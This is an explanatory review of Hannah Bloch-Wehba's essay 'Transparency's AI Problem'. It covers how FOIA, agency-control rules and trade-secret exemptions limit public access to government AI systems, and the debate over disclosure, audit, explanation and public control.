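# Hannah Bloch-Wehba's Essay "Transparency's AI Problem"

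## The essay and the freedom of information law behind it

*Transparency's AI Problem* is an essay by Hannah Bloch-Wehba, then an associate professor of law at Texas A&M University, about how much the public can find out about the artificial intelligence that governments use. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 17 June 2021 in a series called "Data and Democracy", which grew out of a conference that the Institute and the Law and Political Economy Project held in October 2020. Bloch-Wehba writes mainly about American law, above all the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 federal statute that lets anyone request records held by federal agencies.

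Bloch-Wehba calls AI "a notoriously slippery term" and, citing 2019 ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group, defines it broadly as software that can interpret large amounts of data and determine how to act to reach a stated goal. The definition doesn't require machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. The essay therefore covers facial recognition and predictive policing, as well as the risk scores that courts consult at sentencing and the formulas state agencies use to set benefits. Some of these tools are simple enough for an expert to explain, but governments and their suppliers have still kept them secret.

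Bloch-Wehba separates two sources of secrecy. Technical opacity is the difficulty, even for experts, of understanding how a system reaches its outputs. Political-economic opacity comes from who owns, sells and buys a system, and from the law that protects them. Better engineering may reduce technical opacity, but it does not change a contract that forbids a city to release a test report. Bloch-Wehba holds the law's treatment of private suppliers equally responsible for what the public cannot see.

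In outline, her argument runs:

1. Governments increasingly use software to make or guide decisions about people. The public cannot control this unless it knows which systems governments use, how they work and what effects they have.
2. Private companies, or vendors, supply many of these systems and hold most of the important information about them.
3. FOIA and the equivalent state laws bind government bodies and place no direct duty on vendors. Rules about agency control of records and about trade secrets hold back still more.
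4. Explanations for affected individuals and technical audits, the remedies that industry and many scholars favour, give the public no say in whether a government should use a system at all.
5. Governments should therefore use their contracts to impose openness on vendors, publish information about the systems they use, and consult the public before they adopt new ones.

In the published essay, Bloch-Wehba asks for "direct and meaningful algorithmic transparency obligations" on vendors, and most of her proposals would give the public more information. The abstract on her publications page could be read as an attack on disclosure, because it calls for "rethinking FOIA's core commitment to public disclosure of agency records" and for exploring alternatives. She concedes in the essay that transparency does not guarantee accountability and that most people could make little use of the material.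 She still calls transparency "a vital precondition", because journalists and civil society groups can build the expertise to read what ordinary citizens cannot. She objects to a law that puts the whole duty to disclose on the agency that buys a system and none on the vendor that sells it.

### How the law works

Before FOIA, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governed public access to federal records, but agencies had come to treat its provisions as reasons to withhold records. Congress wrote FOIA with the press in mind. The law professor Margaret Kwoka, whose research Bloch-Wehba relies on, describes it as a law "designed by journalists, for journalists".

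Under FOIA, anyone can request a record from a federal agency without giving a reason or showing a connection to the matter. The law gives the agency twenty business days to respond. It must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. These cover, among other things, classified information, trade secrets, legally privileged material, personnel and medical files, and certain law enforcement records. A requester who is refused can sue in federal district court. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, with no duty to defer to the agency, and can order it to release anything it improperly withheld. All 50 states have their own public records laws, many modeled on FOIA.

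Disclosure is thus the default. In 1973 a federal appeals court concluded from this that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, in line with a policy of "maximum access". The Supreme Court has since grown less supportive of that approach, writing in 2019 that exemptions are entitled to "a fair reading". Kwoka (2024) argues in *An Information Commission* that judges have failed to give requesters meaningful recourse, which leaves agencies with little incentive to comply in full.

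Bloch-Wehba contrasts FOIA with the many rules that make companies report to their regulators. A regulator can often compel a firm to turn over information even when it isn't investigating the firm for anything in particular. The regulator uses the information to supervise the firm, and the public may never see it. Bloch-Wehba thinks such powers are essential to expert oversight. But they were never meant to help citizens take part in government, whereas FOIA makes information available to anyone who asks. This distinction matters for the rest of her argument, because an auditor who reads a vendor's files in confidence may well find a fault and have it corrected, but the public won't learn enough to object to the system itself.

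### Three criticisms of FOIA

Bloch-Wehba's general criticisms of the statute do not depend on AI, and she bases them in large part on work by Kwoka and by David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia.

She begins with private industry, which Congress left largely outside FOIA. Governments have since contracted out much of their work, including military and security functions, and the contractors have often kept the records. Her example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere in 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA received dozens of FOIA requests about the disaster and posted records it had released on a public web page. But the main contractor for the shuttle was United Space Alliance, a joint enterprise of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and requesters could not get the records it held. Both organisations worked on the same shuttle for the same public programme,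 but the right of access covered only NASA's records, a difference that had nothing to do with the technology.

The second criticism is that FOIA directs public distrust unevenly. A law that exposes official wrongdoing will create some conflict between citizens and officials, and Bloch-Wehba accepts that some of this is healthy in a democracy. But she worries that because FOIA opens only government files, the scandals it brings to light are government scandals, and the public learns to suspect officials while the companies behind them escape notice. She borrows the phrase "mounting adversarialism" from Pozen's *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), a history of how American transparency law moved from progressive purposes toward libertarian ones. She had also read his earlier article, *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017), which calls FOIA a "reactionary"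 form of transparency that feeds derision of domestic agencies while sparing corporations and the national security agencies similar scrutiny.

Bloch-Wehba states the causal claim more firmly than Pozen does in the passage she quotes. She writes that FOIA's structure "systematically contributes" to the adversarialism. Pozen describes a decline of trust in government that has affected how people use open-government laws, and then considers whether those laws helped to cause the decline. "Causality is exceedingly difficult to establish here," he writes. Elsewhere in the article he is bolder, saying that evidence of FOIA's contribution to anti-government talk "continues to mount". The lopsided exposure follows from the text of the statute and is hard to dispute, but the claim that it affects public trust is a plausible guess.

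The third complaint is that the benefits go to the wrong people. Congress could have limited access to those with good cause, but it chose "any person" on the theory that open access serves democratic participation. But Bloch-Wehba, citing Kwoka, writes that commercial enterprise now accounts for an "overwhelming majority" of requests. She adds that the cost of going to court further favours wealthy private parties.

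The evidence that commercial requesters dominate is strong for some agencies and weak for the government as a whole. Kwoka (2016), in *FOIA, Inc.*, used original datasets from six federal agencies and found that companies were using the cheap request process for private profit, some by reselling the records they obtained. Her companion piece, *Inside FOIA, Inc.* (2016), puts the commercial share of 2013 requests at 69 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission and 79 percent for the Environmental Protection Agency. For the Food and Drug Administration, it gives 85 percent in one place and three-quarters in another. A 1972 congressional survey had already found that businesses and law firms made nearly half of all requests.

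In testimony on records fees, Kwoka (2022) gave figures for a wider group of 60 agencies that together received 577,892 requests in fiscal year 2016, or 73 percent of the federal total.

| Who made the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| People seeking records about themselves | 67% |
| Commercial requesters | 8% |
| News media | 2% |
| Unidentified | 23% |

Even if every unidentified request came from a business, the commercial share would be under a third. Most of the people asking for their own files were immigrants, whose requests Kwoka estimated at roughly 54 percent of all those the federal government received in a year. Bloch-Wehba's "overwhelming majority" is therefore accurate for certain regulators but not for FOIA in general. Her underlying point still holds, because the journalists for whom Congress designed the law are a very small share of its users by either count.

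Heavy private use of FOIA also burdens everyone else. According to *Inside FOIA, Inc.*, the Food and Drug Administration spent about $33.6 million on FOIA in fiscal year 2013 and recovered $328,438 of it, around one percent, from commercial requesters. In a later chapter, the Knight Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*, Kwoka adds that agencies organise their FOIA offices around the kind of request they receive most, so a reporter with an unusual question deals with staff who specialise in something else. She would have agencies publish the records that companies routinely request, without shutting businesses out of FOIA. The Environmental Protection Agency did this when it put environmental records online, searchable by address. The agency estimated that 80 percent of its requests had been for such records. Bloch-Wehba also wants governments to publish information about AI without waiting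 for a request.

Her remedy answers some of the three complaints better than others. Requiring vendors to disclose would close the gap that the Columbia case exposed and spread public suspicion more fairly between officials and suppliers. It would not by itself change who asks for records or who can afford to sue. It might even worsen that problem, because the people most interested in a vendor's disclosures may be its competitors. Bloch-Wehba recognizes this difficulty, suggesting that FOIA's openness to every requester, including commercial rivals, has probably made companies fight harder to keep their trade secrets.

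### The earlier article and the series

A year before the essay, Bloch-Wehba was more hopeful about the same body of law. In *Access to Algorithms*, published in the Fordham Law Review, Bloch-Wehba (2020) argued that scholars looking for ways to make government algorithms accountable had overlooked an obvious one. FOIA, the state public records laws and the First Amendment, which gives the public a right to attend certain court proceedings, together offered "unappreciated legal support" for public access to the systems. She defended disclosure as a remedy at a time when many of her colleagues had dismissed it as useless or legally impossible.

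Bloch-Wehba started with a group of lawsuits by people harmed by an algorithm. In West Virginia, a private company used a proprietary formula to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A 27-year-old woman with cerebral palsy had her annual budget cut from about $130,000 to about $72,000 and had to leave her family's home. She and others sued in 2015. The court found that the state had disclosed neither the factors in the formula nor their weights, and it barred further use of the formula. West Virginia replaced it with a scoring matrix, which it promised to make public.

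Bloch-Wehba counted such cases as victories but thought they put the burden on the wrong people. The litigants were poor or disabled people, public employees and criminal defendants, who had to spend years in court to learn how the government had reached a decision about them. Judges often let the parties see the method but forbade them to share it. Under a records law, a newspaper or advocacy group can instead request the information on everyone's behalf, without having been harmed itself.

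Bloch-Wehba's 2021 essay differs from her 2020 article more in emphasis than in position. In the article, she already acknowledged that vendors could invoke agency control and Exemption 4, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, and she traced the problem largely to the way governments buy software. But she saw grounds for optimism about how courts would resolve those disputes, and she left machine learning "for another day". In the essay, she takes up machine learning, drops the constitutional argument, treats the same legal hurdles as signs of a defect in the statute's design, and puts her hopes in legislation and contracts.

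Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who introduced the series in the Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy* on 10 November 2021, also has a low opinion of FOIA. She writes that many agencies take years to answer all but the simplest requests, and that private companies add to the backlog, sometimes to obstruct an agency's work. She groups the essay with several others under "data publicity", by which she means access to information that someone actively organises for public ends and often grants only on conditions. She contrasts this with the older hope that releasing all data to everyone would serve those ends. Other contributors in this group propose archives where approved researchers could study material that social media platforms have removed, or a legal duty on platforms to share data with such researchers.

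Bloch-Wehba only partly fits the heading. She wants governments to take an active role by planning and bargaining for openness, but she wants the results shared widely and has little interest in a circle of trusted readers. Kapczynski also reports her as arguing that data publicity can be achieved "only through ex ante oversight", meaning control over vendor agreements before they take effect. Bloch-Wehba's claim in the essay is milder. She describes her measures as incomplete and lists contract terms alongside published registers and the work of the press. Bertrall Ross and Douglas Spencer's study, discussed elsewhere in the series, presents a stronger challenge to her. They found that American political parties invested less in mobilising low-income voters where they had more detailed voter data, and Kapczynski concludes that data transparency has no natural relationship to political equality.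 However, the data in their study describe citizens, while Bloch-Wehba wants information about the state and its suppliers.

Kapczynski also suggests in the introduction why those suppliers have become so important. Governments, like private firms, have been under pressure to lower labour costs, and they find it easier to hire outside companies than to keep every kind of technical expert on staff. Knowledge of how a system works then tends to stay with the company that built it.

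## Why government AI stays hidden from records requests

When a company builds a system for a government but doesn't share how it works, the government may have little to release. This political-economic opacity often accompanies technical opacity, but a system can have either one alone.

Breath-testing machines show that software can be kept secret even when experts understand it well enough to criticise it. In several American drink-driving cases, the manufacturer Dräger handed over its source code, the human-readable instructions of its program, under court orders that kept it confidential. Two defence experts examined the code and in 2017 presented a report on its flaws to a convention of defence lawyers. As Bloch-Wehba recounts in *Access to Algorithms*, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter alleging defamation and a breach of the court order, although the report contained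 none of the code.

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numbers a neural network acquires in training, so anyone can download and run it. A city that used one could release the file without a vendor's permission. But neither the city nor an outside expert could reliably explain why the model gave a particular answer, because billions of weights may contribute to it. FOIA can't help with that because it gives access to existing records but doesn't require anyone to explain them. When a records request for an AI system fails on legal grounds, the underlying cause is usually political and economic.

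How often vendors' rights block disclosure depends on how much government AI comes from outside. Bloch-Wehba's Knight Institute essay cites *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 study of federal agencies by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues. She writes that nearly half of the 157 uses of AI in the study came from commercial vendors or from partnerships between government and private enterprise. Agency staff presumably built most of the rest, and vendors' rights don't prevent agencies from releasing information about those systems. The study covers only federal agencies, while many of Bloch-Wehba's examples come from states and cities.

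### Agency control, contracts and trade secrets

FOIA applies only to records that an agency controls. To decide whether an agency controls a record, courts look at what the record's creator intended, how freely the agency can use and dispose of it, and how far the agency has made it part of its own files. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, has called the agency's use of a record the "decisive factor". By that standard, a program that scores benefit claims ought to qualify, because the agency relies on it daily.

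Licensed software is harder to obtain through records requests. In *Tax Analysts v. Department of Justice* (1996), a district judge ruled that the Justice Department did not control a legal research database it had licensed from the publisher West under a contract protecting West's "proprietary rights". In 2020 Bloch-Wehba found some encouragement in the decision, because the judge had reasoned that releasing a research database would not serve FOIA's purposes. She argued that software that makes or guides decisions is different, and that the public should be able to see it whatever the terms of the licence. A year later, in the essay, she emphasised that the control requirement had often prevented the disclosure of licensed technology. Courts had rarely faced a request for proprietary software central to a government decision, so her more hopeful reading was largely untested.

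A vendor has a stronger case against disclosing its software if it never gives the agency a copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data generated, owned and possessed by a private organisation were not agency records, even though federal grants had paid for the research. A company that runs its software on its own servers and sends the agency only the results can make a similar argument.

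Some suppliers also write secrecy into their agreements. The Arnold Foundation offered courts a free tool, the Public Safety Assessment, for estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In return, it required them to promise not to treat the tool like an ordinary public record. ShotSpotter, which sells cities a system of microphones for detecting gunfire, claimed to own the data the system collected. When journalists and researchers began asking police departments for the data, the company sent a "nationwide memo" urging cities to refuse. Some cities agreed that their contracts put the data outside the records laws.

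Such a clause cannot by itself override a records law, and some states forbid agencies from signing one that impairs public access. But an official who is reluctant to release records can cite it as a reason to refuse, and it may also help a vendor establish that its information is confidential under Exemption 4.

That exemption protects both trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person (a term that includes companies), according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4* guide. The D.C. Circuit defines trade secrets fairly narrowly, as secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a business uses to make its products and that result from innovation or substantial effort. Source code can easily fit this definition. In 1998 a federal court in California refused a request for videoconferencing software, reasoning that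 Exemption 4 would protect it even if it were an agency record. The second category is broader and is the subject of most of the recent litigation. It can cover material around the code, such as test results and prices.

### Exemption 4 since 2019

For 45 years, most courts used a test that the D.C. Circuit adopted in 1974. Commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to collect similar information later, or would do "substantial harm" to the supplier's ability to compete with its rivals.

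The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper investigating possible food stamp fraud had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the programme. The lower courts ordered disclosure because they saw no likelihood of substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed, finding no such requirement in the statute. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's business.

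Congress had meanwhile changed the statute. Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees" that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if some other law prohibits disclosure. The *Argus Leader* request predated the Act, which the Court did not mention. Bloch-Wehba therefore had good reason in 2021 to describe the exemption's scope as "currently uncertain".

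Trial judges disagreed about how the 2016 rule applies to Exemption 4. In a case about defence contractors, a California judge decided that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On this view, every disclosure of confidential information harms that interest, so the 2016 rule adds nothing. In a case about border wall contracts, a judge in Washington, D.C., required genuine harm to the supplier's economic or business interests.

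In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit became the first appeals court to settle the question for its own region, and it agreed with the Washington judge. The agency must show foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The harm does not have to be substantial, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, and no one has to put a dollar figure on it.

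Charles Seife still lost his lawsuit over the clinical study reports behind a muscular dystrophy drug, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved over the unanimous objection of the staff who reviewed it. The agency released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the reports he had requested. An executive of the manufacturer explained how rivals could use the redacted details to design their own studies, and one of Seife's experts conceded that the details had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court found this enough to justify the redactions. It called the dispute inside the FDA "concerning" but said that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

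Other courts have focused on the word "commercial". In a 2023 D.C. Circuit case, the Bureau of Prisons had refused to identify the companies that supplied its execution drug, arguing that the companies would lose business if they were named. The court said that information must be commercial in itself, and that the prospect of bad publicity doesn't make it so.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), limited the term to information that is "made to be bought and sold" or that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The court ordered the Labor Department to release 16,755 reports on the job categories, race and sex of federal contractors' employees, which it had withheld after 4,141 contractors objected. According to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026),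 the parties agreed on release dates beginning in February 2026, when the reports were six to ten years old.

Deepa Varadarajan, a law professor at Georgia State University, believes decisions like these can undo some of the damage from *Argus Leader*. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) calls the Second and D.C. Circuit rulings a "promising path forward" and considers the harm requirement potentially the stronger of the two limits. Their influence so far has been uneven. In a case about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, a trial judge accepted that disclosure would help competitors and did not require a "detailed forecast of every possible harm" (Blutstein, 2024, *Court opinion issued Oct. 21, 2024*). The Sixth Circuit reversed part of that decision in *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), but on the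 ground that some of the documents were not commercial or financial, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), and it let the authority withhold others.

The most recent ruling is discouraging for anyone who wants to see an algorithm. Tyson Foods had given the Department of Agriculture an accounting method and a production plan to support its request to label its beef as climate-friendly. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a district court upheld the withholding of parts of both documents on 24 August 2026. The court found that the withheld parts were both trade secrets and confidential information, and that disclosing them would foreseeably cause competitive harm. An accounting method, like a scoring formula, is a company's way of turning data into a result that officials may rely on.

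The recent rulings have narrowed the exemption, but they offer little help to someone asking for code. Requesters have done best when the information was about a company's workforce or might embarrass the company, and worst when it was about how the company makes or designs its product. Most of what outsiders want to know about a vendor's AI is about the product. Software sold by a vendor is also "made to be bought and sold", so it fits the Ninth Circuit's definition.

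### One request, four records

Suppose a federal benefits agency licenses a tool that gives every claim a fraud score. The vendor trained the software on claims from several clients and runs it on its own servers, and the contract contains a secrecy clause. Before signing, the agency received a report from the vendor on the tool's accuracy. A journalist now asks for the source code, the training data, the accuracy report and the contract.

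- Source code. The vendor wrote it, owns it and holds the only copy, so the agency will say that it does not control it. The journalist can reply that the agency relies on the code for every claim, but would have to persuade a court that this matters more than possession. If the agency did have a copy, it would invoke the protection for trade secrets.
- Training data. Control is again the main barrier, except for any claims that the agency itself supplied. Those are agency records, and the difficulty there is the claimants' privacy, which would exist without a vendor.
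- Test report. This is in the agency's files and influenced its decision, so control should not be an issue. The vendor will call the report confidential business information. Courts have treated records of a product's health and safety performance as commercial, so the dispute would probably turn on harm. A vendor that feared imitation of its methods would have a better case than one that feared embarrassment. If the agency's own staff had run the test, Exemption 4 would generally not cover their findings, because the agency would not have obtained them from an outside person.
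- Contract. The agency is a party to it and plainly controls it, and the secrecy clause does not remove it from FOIA. The journalist would probably receive a copy with the prices and some of the terms blacked out. The Department of Justice's *S. Env't L. Ctr. v. TVA* (2023) describes a ruling that allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to withhold contract provisions on rates, terms, pricing and business strategy.

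The vendor would take part throughout a records request. Agencies normally notify a company when someone requests information that may be confidential, and the company can file a "reverse-FOIA" suit to prevent its release. In the Seife case, the FDA and the manufacturer spent weeks adding and removing redactions together. The Labor Department released contractors' workforce reports unless the contractors objected.

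### What requesters have obtained

Bloch-Wehba acknowledges that records requests sometimes work. Her main example is *NRDC v. EPA* (2020), in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used in setting policy on greenhouse gas emissions from cars. The agency had tried to withhold the model under Exemption 5, which among other things protects officials' deliberations before they reach a decision, but the Second Circuit rejected the claim.

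The case shows that FOIA can apply to an algorithm, but it hardly tests her argument about vendors, because the model was the agency's own and the dispute was about the government's deliberations rather than a company's secrets. An Illinois court reached a similar result in 2018, when the *Chicago Tribune* sought records of the statistical method that Cook County used to value property for tax. A 2006 case involved a proprietary model that the EPA had used to forecast the costs and benefits of pollution rules. The court there also rejected the agency's claim that the records were deliberative. In 2020, Bloch-Wehba knew of no court that had accepted such a claim for an automated decision system.

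People have also used records laws to obtain some data from vendors' systems. A handful of cities released ShotSpotter's data over the company's objections. Researchers used this data to study gun violence but had to buy other cities' data from ShotSpotter. Activists have used records requests to expose dealings between police departments and technology companies, and Bloch-Wehba calls the laws "essential" for that purpose. A requester therefore has a fair chance of learning that a government bought a system and from whom, but a much smaller chance of learning how it works.

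Governments may also lack the records that requesters need, according to a study that Bloch-Wehba cites. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs that state and local governments used. They wanted to find out how useful and fair the programs were and what policy choices they contained, but they almost never received enough to judge. Excessive trade secret claims were a problem, but a larger one was that governments had often not recorded what they wanted a program to do and whether it did it, or had not obtained an adequate account from the vendor of how it had developed the program. Narrowing Exemption 4 would not have helped with documents that governments did not have. The study predates *Argus Leader*, so it can't show how much that decision has changed.

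### Trade secrets in criminal cases

A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to see a system than a records requester does, because the Constitution gives defendants a right to challenge the evidence against them. But trade secrecy has obstructed defendants too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin court had used COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, in sentencing him. The developer, Northpointe, considered the program a trade secret and would not disclose its code. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using it. Loomis could check the information about him that the program used, such as his criminal history. The court also required a warning to sentencing judges that the tool was proprietary and might be inaccurate, but judges still have no way of telling how inaccurate a score is.

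Bloch-Wehba has since argued that trade secrecy harms the public as well as the defendant. Discussing her paper *Rights, Knowledge, and Capture in the Datafied State* on the legal podcast The Geek in Review in August 2026, she said that many tools reach the police and the courts without meaningful testing, and that the contest between prosecution and defence is "the way the public gets information about whether this tool works". If trade secrecy prevents the defence from examining a tool, nobody produces that information, and the authorities can keep using a faulty tool in other cases.

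A New York case supports Bloch-Wehba's argument. The city's crime laboratory built a program to assess whether a person's DNA was present in a mixed sample, and used it in more than 1,300 cases by its own estimate. No defendant saw the source code until 2016, when a federal judge ordered the government to give it to an expert working for one defendant, Kevin Johnson. The expert concluded that the program's accuracy should be "seriously questioned". A protective order kept many of his findings secret until the news organisation ProPublica, which Bloch-Wehba represented, asked the court to unseal them. The city then gave up its claim that the code was proprietary, and ProPublica published it.

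The city built the DNA program itself and claimed to own it, so a rule aimed only at private suppliers would not have covered it. No one else learned anything from Johnson's access to the code until a news organisation intervened. Besides trials, government testing can also provide public evidence. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published tests of facial recognition software that found more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. But developers choose whether to submit their software, so a vendor that expects a bad result can decline.

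## Explanation, audit or public control

Scholars and technology companies have proposed ways besides records requests to make government AI accountable. In her Knight Institute essay, Bloch-Wehba calls much of this work important but thinks it has changed what people mean by "transparency" and "accountability".

The words can refer to at least four things. A government can publish information about a system, prove that it followed its own rules, explain a decision to the person affected, or let the public decide whether to use the system at all. West Virginia used a formula to cut the disabled woman's care budget, and her case shows how much these four differ.

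| What the state could have done | What it would have offered her | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the formula, its weights and any test results | A newspaper or disability group could have looked for faults on everyone's behalf | Any power to make the state abandon a formula that people knew to be bad |
| Prove that it applied the same rule to everyone | Assurance that no official had singled her out or changed the rule after seeing her file | Any view of the rule, which might be harsh or foolish |
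| Explain her result | The facts that lowered her budget, and a chance to correct mistakes | Evidence of how the formula treated other people |
| Hold a public vote before adopting the formula | A chance to join with others to stop it or set conditions | A check on her own figure, or any guarantee that the majority would take her side |

Bloch-Wehba cares most about publication and public approval. Her complaint about the scholarship is that it concentrates on proof and explanation.

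### Proving that an agency followed its rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, doubt that publishing source code does much good. Most people can't read it, and experts miss problems in it. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could inspect. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it derived from the data. Publishing some rules, such as the one a tax authority uses to choose returns for audit, would also help people evade them. A person who has read the rule may still wonder whether the agency used it in their case.

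Kroll and colleagues therefore want agencies to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they decided every case under the same rules, fixed in advance. Their proposal relies on two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, is a short string of data computed from a file. Outsiders can't read the file from the string, and the agency can't later substitute a different file. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, two millionaires could use one to find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much they have.

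A benefits agency could combine the tools like this:

1. The agency writes its rule as software and publishes a commitment to it, perhaps in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to establish the date. The rule stays secret.
2. For each claim, it publishes a commitment to the claimant's data and another to the result.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces the committed result.
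4. Anyone with the technical skill can check the proof. They can also check that the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, so the agency can't quietly use a different rule for some people.
5. If a claimant sues, a court can order the agency to reveal the rule and the data, and can confirm that they match the commitments.

Some proofs can show more than consistency. A lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender had been different. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can apply a bad policy with perfect consistency.

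Bloch-Wehba objects that this kind of accountability leaves out the public. It permits much secrecy as long as people can be reassured that officials followed the rules, and it "says nothing about how to achieve democratic oversight or public participation". She adds that it leaves developers considerable discretion, because they can account for their procedures without revealing their trade secrets.

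Her worry about secrecy is reasonable. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a cryptographic scheme for "public auditability of secret data with secret laws" that would let citizens verify compliance with rules they cannot read. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court-ordered surveillance. Secrecy is easier to justify there because a suspect who learned of an order could sabotage the investigation, a risk that does not arise with a formula for care budgets.

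Bloch-Wehba is less fair to *Accountable Algorithms* on participation and discretion. The article's section on accountability to the public argues that outsiders could check a system without relying on the organisation that runs it. The article also warns legislators against leaving policy details to programmers, who probably lack expertise in the policy and are unlikely to face political consequences. In an earlier blog post with the same title (2016), the researchers propose that transparency be "supplemented by design changes that make transparency more effective". However, their scheme does not include a point at which the public can reject the rule.

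### The right to an explanation

A right to explanation would entitle people to an understandable account of automated decisions about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives the idea some legal force. One popular way to provide such an account is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. For example, an applicant rejected by an automated immigration system might learn that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank.

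The agency can give such an answer without revealing how the system works, so a vendor has little reason to object. Bloch-Wehba describes this, with some irony, as "a perfect balancing" of the vendor's commercial interest against the individual's dignity. She criticizes this approach for turning accountability into a matter of individual rights. Applicants learn only about their own cases, not whether the system is wrong for a whole group or why the government bought it. But she notes law professor Margot Kaminski's point that several of the most compelling proposals combine individual rights with oversight of the whole system.

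In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk goes further and argues that a counterfactual can increase the state's power over the person who receives it. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving home. The parents could not question the advice and would hardly dare to ignore it. Pamuk recognises that human officials make similar demands, but parents can argue with an official.

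Explanations can still be useful despite both criticisms. Someone who lost a benefit because of a wrong entry in their file needs to know about that entry, and publishing the source code won't reveal it.

### The argument from high stakes

Bloch-Wehba relies on cases in which automated decisions did serious harm. Her argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Governments already use privately supplied automation for decisions that can ruin people. Indiana privatised and automated its welfare applications in 2007, and more than a million denials followed, many of them mistaken. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency asked technology companies to automate its system, which malfunctioned and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Many had their wages seized or had to pay penalties. West Virginia's cuts in 2015 left disabled adults without home care, and some ended up in institutions.
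2. People exposed to such harm should have a meaningful voice in the policy, and they need information to use it.
3. Vendors hold much of that information. Their promises of fair and explainable products do not give anyone a voice.
4. Some objections would remain even if a system worked well. When Bloch-Wehba wrote, 26 states let police compare suspects' photographs with the pictures on driving licences. More accurate software would not settle whether the police should be able to search those pictures.
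5. The public must therefore be able to decide whether governments use a system. People subject to algorithmic policing, she writes, usually don't want an explanation: "They want the decision not to take place at all."

The conclusion fits policing much better than welfare. Someone who applies for home care needs the state to make a decision and wants it to be a good one. A duty to explain each finding, or a routine check by staff, might also have caught Michigan's false accusations before the state took anyone's wages. Bloch-Wehba's welfare cases are good evidence that automation can do great harm, but they don't show that explanation and audit are the wrong remedies.

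In policing, the difficulty is who should decide. Bloch-Wehba refers sometimes to "affected individuals and communities" and sometimes to "the public", but these groups may disagree. A city's majority could approve facial recognition that the police will use mainly in a few neighbourhoods. A public vote may restrain the police and their suppliers, but it gives a minority little protection from the majority. Not all critics of biased policing reject the technology. Bloch-Wehba cites Bennett Capers, who suggests that widespread surveillance could reduce racial profiling, and Andrew Ferguson, who thinks the data from predictive policing could help hold officers to account. She replies that these hopes depend on the technology itself being free of bias.

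### Is disclosure enough?

Some scholars think agencies that use machine learning can already be as open as the law requires. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", the public's ability to see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", the government's duty to give reasons for its actions. American law requires only a limited amount of each. They conclude that an agency can lawfully let an algorithm determine outcomes if it explains the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

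A vendor's secrecy can still cause an agency to violate the law. A Houston school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor scores. Nine teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim proceed. The judge wrote that without the equations and the code, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". Coglianese and Lehr point out that the district might still have won at trial if it could have adequately explained the scores without exposing trade secrets.

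Coglianese and Lehr's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks opaque systems are automatically illegal. But Bloch-Wehba claims that the law requires too little, and they expressly decline to say how much information governments ought to release. They even mention a solution she favours, that agencies limit or waive trade secret protection in their contracts. They disagree with her mainly about the future, because they expect unease about algorithmic government to fade as explanations improve. If she is right about facial recognition, better explanations won't remove the main objection to it.

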